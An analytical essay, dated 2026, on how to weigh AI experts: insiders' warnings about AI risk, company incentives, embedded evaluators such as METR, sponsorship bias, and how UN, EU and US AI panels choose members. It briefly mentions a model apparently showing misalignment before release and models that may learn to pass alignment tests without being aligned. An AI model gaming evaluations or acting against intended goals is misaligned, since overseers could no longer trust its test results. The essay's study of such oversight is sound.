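A reputation for care attracts customers, recruits and friendly regulators. Leaders who want one have a reason to talk gravely about AI in general and calmly about their own safeguards. The reputation may also have little basis. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, but that both it and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety. But caution sometimes loses a company business. Axios' *Safety guardrails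 loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that when Anthropic refused a military use of its models on safety grounds, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later.

Loyalty to colleagues leads staff to soften criticism or keep it inside the company. In a company whose staff see themselves as guarding the world against AI, loyalty may instead make them slow to question a shared fear. Confidentiality terms keep details out of both warnings and reassurances, so the public hears that the tests were alarming, or that they went well, but can't check either claim. On balance, these terms favor reassurance, because people take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

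### Advertising the danger and playing it down

Some critics think companies warn about their products to make them sound powerful. The Blaze compared a recent warning from Anthropic to OpenAI's 2019 announcement that its language model GPT-2 was too risky to release. OpenAI published the full model within the year, and later models vastly outperform it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made a related charge on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, saying that AI chief executives who ask governments for more regulation have deeply conflicted motives.

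Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If anything, he said, executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Several of Mills's sources also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

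One case lets outsiders compare a company's public and private statements. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

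Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its estimate but hid how close the figure was to two. A company that wanted to advertise its power would have rounded up, so this case fits the charge of playing risks down. It is only one case, and the private doubts ran in both directions. Both charges can also be true of different statements. An executive might exaggerate what next year's models will do to the economy and understate how badly this year's model behaved in a test.

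### When a warning costs the speaker something

People often say that a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves more trust. American courts apply a version of this idea to hearsay. They may admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to that person that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. By the same reasoning, when company leaders or staff give a warning that hurts their own interests, it suggests that they believe the warning but not that they are right.

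Invented numbers show how much stronger the evidence of sincere belief is when a speaker gives something up to warn of a danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a researcher believes the company's models are a grave danger. If 10 percent of believers would resign in public over it, and only 0.5 percent of nonbelievers would, a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises that probability to 95 percent. Suppose instead that the speaker is a chief executive whose warnings also attract investors, and the listener starts from the same 50 percent. If 80 percent of executives who believed in the danger would warn of it, and 40 percent of those who didn't would too, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to only 67 percent.

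An insider who sincerely warns of a danger may still be wrong. Suppose insiders would come to believe in a grave danger 60 percent of the time if it existed and 40 percent if it didn't. A listener who started at even odds and knew that one insider sincerely believed in the danger should put its probability at 60 percent. Once the public accepts that many insiders are sincere, another resignation adds little unless the person leaving offers new evidence.

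Part of a warning can also go against the speaker's interest while another part serves it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court held that when a confession mixes damaging and self-serving remarks, the hearsay exception covers only the damaging ones. Warnings about AI can be divided the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", and quoted an essay in which Dario Amodei, his chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. The admission about Anthropic's limits is damaging. The proposal that everyone slow down may be right, but it would also suit a company near the front of the race, so it should be judged on its arguments.

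To apply the principle, a listener needs to know what the speaker owns and when they can sell it, whether they have lost anything by making the statement, and who would gain if people acted on it. It also helps to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the danger were small.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a warning in August 2026 that passes only some of these tests. OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, meaning that it acted against the goals people intended. Delaying a flagship product before a share sale is costly, which makes the warning more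 credible. But OpenAI gave the news to Axios first, which helped it manage the publicity, and only two weeks later it said that it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. The hint of misalignment deserves more trust than the claim about Astra's power, because misalignment is a much worse selling point than a critical level of hacking skill.

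Huang's reassurance on the same podcast passes none of the tests. He said that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling an end-of-the-world story out of science fiction. Nvidia sells the chips on which most frontier models run, so it would probably sell more if the public feared AI less. Huang had reason to say this whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio of his saying it is close to 1. He may still be right, and listeners can judge any arguments he offers, but his lack of worry adds almost nothing to them. Anthropic has a similar interest, but its reassurance in August was more useful. The company said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, and someone can check whether they were.

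### Leaders, serving staff and people who have left

Current leaders know the company's plans and budgets, which few researchers see, but they also have the largest holdings, and anything they say in public may influence investors or regulators. Current staff are closer to the test results but can lose their jobs for speaking out, and how much they risk depends on the company. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while leading a team at Anthropic, and was still warning about the pace of development later that month. His candor is a good sign about Anthropic, but it also means that he probably risked less by giving these warnings than someone at a stricter company would have.

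People who have left a company can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date within months. They also gain new interests, such as an audience, a book or a nonprofit that needs donors, and they have a motive to justify leaving. Some have given strong evidence of their sincerity by being willing to lose a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

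Staff at AI companies were worried about safety before the current models existed. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to allow criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public when other channels failed.

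Reporters tend to group departures together even when people leave for different reasons. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) put several in one story. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic that month, partly to write poetry. In his letter, he named AI as one of several connected crises that put the world in peril. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, wrote in *The New York Times* that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT and to how it might lead the company to use what people tell the chatbot in confidence. She was well placed to judge that, but her resignation is not evidence about the risk of extinction. Coxon's position is also narrower than the headlines suggest. According to eWeek, he doesn't think Anthropic is cutting corners now. He fears that competition will eventually force even a careful company to accept greater risks, which is a forecast about how companies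 and states will behave.

Some of these people would have more legal protection today. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier companies from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only reports to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, so it gives little protection to a pretraining researcher who posts his fears on X. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, so it helps only when a company has broken the rules.

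### Outsiders whom the companies let in

Companies can also make experts of outsiders by letting them see what staff see. A researcher who has spent a month with unreleased models knows things that an equally able outsider doesn't, and legislators notice this. In September 2026 a House committee held a briefing on incidents in which people had lost control of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) lists METR as one of four organizations there, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. A company that decides who gets access therefore confers expert status, and it has an obvious stake in whom it picks.

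Until recently, companies tightly controlled what outside reviewers could publish. The four companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

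In October Anthropic gave up the veto for a team of six METR staff working in its offices, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

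| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and must approve each Transluce staff member |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Separate limits for each assessor; Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto by Anthropic | The assessors, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
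| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and delays to publication |
| What readers learn about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | Transluce and Apollo can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the staff's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.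 OpenAI responded, according to NPR, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because staff fear those models most. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, which won't be made public.

Even under Anthropic's better terms, readers cannot see much of the key evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and arguably a safety reason, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, much as they previously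 had to trust Anthropic.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant that close to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. These are sound objections to calling METR a regulator, but they are weaker objections to its findings, because METR noticed that Anthropic's public figure gave readers too little information and said so. By Goldman's test for followers, METR's agreement with Anthropic on other points therefore has some evidential value.

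METR is funded by donations, although companies give it model access and free usage, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Both still depend on companies inviting them back. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027 are undecided. Goodfire's main readers, by contrast, will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests that money isn't its main motive.

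Even unlimited access wouldn't make an evaluator's verdict easy to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. The remedy Cotra proposes is to make the evidence transparent, which most of the terms in the table make harder.

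### What drug research suggests about sponsors

Medical researchers have studied for decades how companies influence research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies of drug and device trials and found that trials sponsored by the manufacturer reached favorable conclusions about 34 percent more often than others. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. A trial can follow every rule and still favor its sponsor, for example by comparing a new drug with too small a dose of an old one.

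How trials are published matters as much as how they are designed. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what appeared in journals. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and wrote up 11 as if the drug had worked. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the agency judged 51 percent positive.

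The same mechanism applies to AI, though the numbers carry over less well. OpenAI can't stop Transluce from publishing an unfavorable result about a released model, but the agreement keeps all results about internal-only models unpublished, and readers can't know whether those would have looked worse. Turner could measure the bias only because a government agency held the complete record. Nobody holds such a record for tests of frontier models, though an unredacted report to a safety committee is a small start. The direction of the bias is also less certain. A drug maker nearly always gains from a finding that its drug is safe and effective, while an AI company can sometimes gain from a finding that its model is alarmingly capable. Readers should discount favorable findings about a model's obedience roughly as they would those from a sponsored trial, but they have no similar rule for findings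 about its capabilities.

### Public confidence in the companies

In surveys for Pew's 2025 report, 59 percent of the American public and 55 percent of the AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so distrust of the companies doesn't mean that people would rather rely on officials.

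Pew asked about companies' conduct, and someone can expect a company to behave badly while still believing its warnings. A person who thinks executives care mostly about profit has reason to take notice when one describes a danger that could reduce sales. The question also didn't distinguish between people within a company, so the answers don't show whether respondents would believe a researcher who had just resigned rather than her former chief executive.

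## How governments choose members of expert panels on advanced AI

Governments that don't want to depend on AI companies for advice can appoint their own experts. Three international panels were at work in 2026: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the European Union's scientific panel under its AI Act, and the team behind the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. Ministers and reporters will treat anyone on these panels as an expert. How much membership shows about a person's competence depends on what evidence the selectors considered and what other criteria they applied.

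### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 people who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and then recommend a list of 40 people to it. His criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. At most two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees couldn't serve.

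Candidates for the United Nations panel had about five weeks to apply. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, they had to fill in a form and email a CV of at most three pages, and the position is unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. There were about 65 applicants for each place. Guterres explains in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO.

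The UN has published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its account doesn't explain how the reviewers compared candidates or narrowed 2,600 names to 40. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told journalists in February that the 40 were chosen for their globally recognised expertise, with geography and gender also playing a part. The resolution had asked for outstanding expertise, which a person can have without being recognised for it. With up to 7,800 pages of CVs to read in about three months, the reviewers could hardly have avoided relying on reputation. That is a reasonable way to keep out people who know nothing, but it would do little for an unrecognised talent like the young Ramanujan.

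The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on February 12, 2026. Appointments like this often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favor, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and Newsday reports that she also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen it.

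Ukraine supported having a panel but abstained. Its representative had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions and a managing role at a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists only one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

The Assembly voted on the whole list, so a government that doubted one candidate had to accept him, abstain or reject all 40. Neither the American nor the Ukrainian objection was about how much any candidate knew about AI. The vote is good evidence that most governments will accept the panel's reports as coming from a legitimate body, but it shows almost nothing about any single member's competence. The American complaint about transparency is partly justified, because nobody outside the UN can check how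 the reviewers chose.

### The EU panel

The EU panel has a narrower job and more power. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a majority of its members agree, it can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, that a model may pose a systemic risk. If a third of the panel supports the request, a member working on a task can also ask the office to have the Commission demand information from a company.

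The European Commission chooses the members itself, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. Applicants also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including testing what models can do, protecting a company's models from theft, and risks that emerge from a model's own behavior, such as deception and loss of control. This call is much closer to AI catastrophe than the UN's, which also invited specialists in agriculture and online harms.

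Applicants sent a CV (preferably no more than four pages), a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests. They could add a letter from a public authority vouching for their expertise, and the Commission could ask for publications later.

The European Commission named 60 members in June 2026. The rules call for one to three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, provided that someone from the country meets the criteria and the panel can still cover the fields it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The members include someone from each of the 27 EU countries but nobody from Liechtenstein, and 11 come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. The Commission prefers a candidate of the underrepresented sex only when two candidates are equally qualified.

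Members can't work for a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one, during their two-year term. They must declare their jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments, patents and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations. If a member declares an interest, the Commission can exclude them from particular discussions or votes instead of disqualifying them.

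The bar on contracts applies to an expert's own contracts, but the regulation doesn't specify whether it also covers an employer's agreement with a company. Marius Hobbhahn, a member, co-founded Apollo Research, which in November became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. The declaration form covers support for the research organization a member belongs to, and members must update it when their circumstances change, so the public should at least be able to see such a tie.

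### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but the advisers don't write it. The British government, which hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the project. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations gave "technical feedback only", and a separate team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the text. The listed nominators include China, India, Kenya and Ukraine but not the United States.

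The report gives less detail about how its writers were chosen. It lists their names and institutions and explains that drafts go first to outside specialists and then to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organizations. Its description of the process gives no criteria for choosing writers and mentions no open call. Bengio led the team and had ultimate responsibility for the report, so presumably he and the people around him chose the writers.

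A chair who has worked in the field for decades can judge colleagues' research directly instead of relying on 2,600 CVs, and he bears the consequences if they write badly. But he may also favor people who share his opinions. Bengio is among the most worried of the famous researchers, but his team's views are more mixed. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and both are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. None of the listed writers worked for a frontier company, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reviewed drafts.

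### What the selectors examined

| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who nominates** | Candidates apply themselves; governments may also nominate | Candidates apply themselves | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; no public nominations for writers |
| **Who decides** | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly votes on the whole list | The European Commission | The nominating bodies for advisers; for writers, presumably the chair and his team |
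| **Evidence of competence** | Application form and a CV of up to three pages | PhD or equivalent experience, CV, scientific impact, publications on request | No published test |
| **What else they balance** | Region, gender, discipline and level of development; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Nationality, gender and field | Advisers come from many countries; no stated rule for writers |
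| **Interests** | Candidates must disclose them to the UN; no bar on company staff | No employees or contractors of AI providers; public declarations | Writers' institutions appear in the report; companies review drafts |

None of the published rules or criteria covers whether a candidate's past predictions came true. The UN listed foresight and scenario-building among the fields it wanted, and the EU listed the forecasting of AI capabilities and risks. Someone could therefore be chosen as a forecaster without showing that any of their forecasts were right. On its form, the EU asks candidates about expert opinions and testimony from the past five years, but only to identify possible conflicts of interest.

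For much of the EU panel's work, it doesn't matter greatly that the Commission didn't ask applicants for a forecasting record. Published research is better evidence that someone can design a fair test of a model. A forecasting record is more relevant to qualified alerts, because members who vote for one are judging what a model might do once millions of people can use it. The Commission could have asked each applicant for a few dated predictions about what AI models would be able to do, with a note on how they turned out. These would have fit on half a page and given the Commission evidence of forecasting skill, which "scientific impact" doesn't measure.

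### Political legitimacy and scientific credibility

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments may ignore the results of a body that brings them science if they have no part in its work, but that the science becomes suspect if they are too involved. Governments regard such a body as legitimate if it represents countries like theirs and responds to their priorities. Scientists find it credible if it uses rigorous methods and can publish findings that governments would rather not hear.

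The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by giving governments and scientists separate jobs. Governments help to set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists assess the evidence and write the underlying chapters. A government that has approved a sentence about warming can't easily dismiss it the following year. The process involves a lot of bargaining, and an assessment takes six or seven years. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. A report on AI that came out in 2026 after seven years of work would have been planned around the capabilities of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

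The UN's AI panel is supposed to report every year, so it can't copy the IPCC's procedure. Governments' role was to appoint the members, and the United Nations states that it doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. Developing countries had wanted a larger role in nominating experts and some way to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. According to Oweke, the negotiators settled for a vague resolution that left out rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI panel's members have to write their own while also producing the reports.

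Governments don't edit the text, so most of the panel's legitimacy has to come from its membership. This explains why the UN gives so much weight to region and gender, and why Ukraine cared so much about one member out of 40. A parliament that wants a panel's advice to survive a change of government has good reason to choose members this way. But a committee looking for one adviser on AI catastrophe can't assume that a member who adds to the panel's legitimacy is also one of the 40 best people to ask.

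The need for agreement also affects what a panel says about catastrophe. In June 2026 the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, briefed the General Assembly before the first report came out. According to the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she said that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This tendency matters more for catastrophe than for most subjects. Suppose 10 members put the chance of losing control of AI at 20 percent and the other 30 put it at 1 percent. All 40 could sign a sentence saying that loss of control "cannot be ruled out", but a minister who read it would not learn the two figures or that the panel was split.

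### Whether the UN panel has shown its independence

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report at the start of July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel hadn't shown its independence from either companies or states. They point out that it had published no declarations of its members' interests. It named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. They stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that readers have to take its independence on trust.

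They also found problems in the text. The report warns that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. It also gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining how the panel ranked its topics. Tucker and colleagues note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. A panel without those interests might also put the worst outcomes first, but without a published method, outsiders can't tell whether the ranking came from the evidence or from the choice of members.

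The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interest, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and to set up a committee that can tell members to withdraw from a discussion. The IPCC was founded in 1988 but approved its first conflict of interest policy only in 2011, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024). This partly excuses the UN panel, which is less than a year old, for not having one.

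The excuse is weaker for AI because the companies have a more direct presence on the panel, whose 40 members include staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Before the UN set up the panel, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. It would have allowed people with industry ties to join working groups, with at most three in each. The UN chose to require disclosure instead. Company staff know things about current models that outsiders don't, so there is a case for including some of them. It is much harder to justify keeping their declarations private, since the resolution already obliges members to give this information to the UN.

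At the June briefing, before the criticism appeared, the EU's representative asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given how many members had links to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. Ressa answered the questions about independence by saying that the UN had balanced the membership by discipline, gender and geography, that members served as individuals, that they drafted the report together and kept dissent visible, and that the panel would keep talking to every region. None of these measures specifies when a member from Meta, for example, should withdraw from a discussion because of a conflict of interest. The promise to keep dissent visible also looks doubtful now, because Tucker and colleagues found that the report presented a smooth consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point".

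In September, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation of members' ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the headline of *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The panel doesn't appear to have published its members' declarations or adopted new rules on conflicts since then. Readers can still check some of the panel's claims against other sources, but should choose them carefully. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Agreement between the two reports is therefore little extra evidence for the UN panel's claims.

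### Advisory boards in the United States

American officials have tended to choose AI advisers for the positions they hold. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, picked 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, civil rights leaders, a governor and a mayor. The EU's rules would have excluded all five chief executives.

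Choosing them made sense because the department wanted companies to follow the board's advice, and a chief executive who has helped write a recommendation can order staff to carry it out. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, which set out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and operators of infrastructure. But a seat on the board showed very little about its holder's expertise on AI catastrophe, except that the holder ran something important. In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, and the board's members lost their seats even though no one had judged their advice to be bad.

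The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology now has a more prominent role. President Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025, and in March 2026 he named its first members, mostly technology executives and investors, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The president can choose whom he likes. Congress set more specific criteria for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which it created by law in 2020. The Secretary of Commerce must appoint people from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories who are qualified to advise on topics such as AI research, ethics, standards and security. Neither set of rules requires evidence that a candidate has judged AI's dangers correctly in the past.

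The UN could use a distinction that American law makes between members of advisory committees. The government may appoint people for their own judgment, which makes them special government employees subject to conflict-of-interest laws. It may also appoint people to represent a group, such as an industry or a union, and everyone then expects them to argue for that group. The EU similarly has a scientific panel for independent experts and a separate advisory forum for industry, civil society and academia. A chief executive can be a useful committee member if appointed as a representative.

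### Whether balance adds expertise or dilutes it

Defenders of balanced panels say that members from many regions and disciplines make a panel more competent as well as more acceptable. This is plainly true for much of the UN panel's work. Its preliminary report covers how AI serves speakers of small languages, how it affects children, and what it can do for farmers. A computer scientist in Uganda may know things about these subjects that researchers in California haven't thought to ask about, much as the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew where their animals grazed.

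The defense also works for part of the question about catastrophe. An estimate of the risk depends on how governments will respond to dangerous AI, and a panel without Chinese members would struggle to judge what China will do. A mix of nationalities is less clearly useful for predicting whether a model will deceive its testers.

People with different training can correct one another's mistakes. Suppose five specialists from the same school are each right 70 percent of the time about some yes-or-no question. They use the same method and always agree, so their majority vote is also right 70 percent of the time. Now suppose three people with unrelated methods are each right 65 percent of the time. Their majority is right about 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than the specialists. If they are each right only 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 65 percent of the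 time, less often than the specialists. Variety therefore helps only when the people who bring it are nearly as accurate as those they replace and really do think differently.

Nationality is an uncertain sign of whether panel members would notice each other's errors. The UN panel has members of 37 nationalities, but at least six of its 40 members teach at American universities, and four of those six are nationals of Senegal, Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These four may understand their home regions far better than their American colleagues do, but they have probably read the same papers on the behavior of AI models and learned the same methods. To catch errors about loss of control, a selector would do better to mix machine learning researchers with security specialists, accident investigators, and skeptics of the whole idea.

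The opposite worry is that choosing members for balance fills seats with people who know less. If 500 of the UN's 2,600 applicants were excellent, the reviewers could have met every regional and gender target without lowering their standards. If only 30 were, no rule could have filled all 40 seats with excellent members, and the limit of two per nationality might have kept some of the 30 out. Nobody outside the UN knows which case is closer to the truth. Apart from the two co-chairs, only two members have published biographies that mention AI safety or alignment, but each biography is only a few lines long, so this doesn't settle the question.

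The EU panel is some evidence that quotas by themselves don't do much harm. It has stricter rules on nationality than the UN, yet many of its members study or test the dangers of advanced models. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, and on AI that improves itself. Having 60 seats to fill and a narrower subject helped the Commission. The Commission also put competence first, since its national minimum applies only when a qualified person has applied, and its gender preference only breaks ties. The UN's resolution lists both expertise and balance without ranking them.

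If the UN panel is thin on catastrophic risk, that probably has more to do with the breadth of its subject than with where its members come from. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel had seven working groups, on subjects from economics to child safety, and that members ranked and chose the groups where they thought they could contribute most. A minister who wants to know how likely people are to lose control of an AI system should therefore find out which members drafted that part of the report and what those few members have worked on.

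## How news coverage, influence lists and podcasts make experts

Most people know the experts on AI from newspapers, podcasts and magazine lists. Hardly anyone looks up who drafted a chapter of a UN report. The officials and donors who later choose among AI experts have usually seen the same media coverage.

### Finding an expert on deadline

In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, Jon Kåre Time (2025) describes a reporter working alone on a Sunday who needs a quick article about new dietary guidelines. The reporter will most likely call someone publicly known for having opinions on the subject. Journalists traditionally rank university researchers highest and treat think tanks and campaign groups as biased. But according to research reviewed in the paper, they also want someone nearby who is free at short notice, explains things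 well and will state a clear opinion. One of the most important factors is whether other journalists have already used the same expert.

The university post is the only one of these criteria that has much to do with knowledge. Thirty articles that quote the same person may all go back to one reporter's choice. The media scholar Matt Carlson describes a circle in which an expert gains authority from appearing in the news and the outlet gains authority from quoting an expert. Quoting also saves reporters work, because they can print a claim without proving it, and the source takes the blame if it is wrong. Some reporters have already settled on a conclusion and only need an expert to back it, so they can call another if the first one won't.

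These habits don't always produce bad choices. A study of German COVID-19 coverage found that journalists tended to pick scientists with high expertise, though earlier research had often found a weak correlation between scientific expertise and media appearances. Reporters covering a pandemic can look for people who have published on coronaviruses, but if they look for people who have published on AI, they will mostly find machine learning researchers, many of whom have never studied catastrophe.

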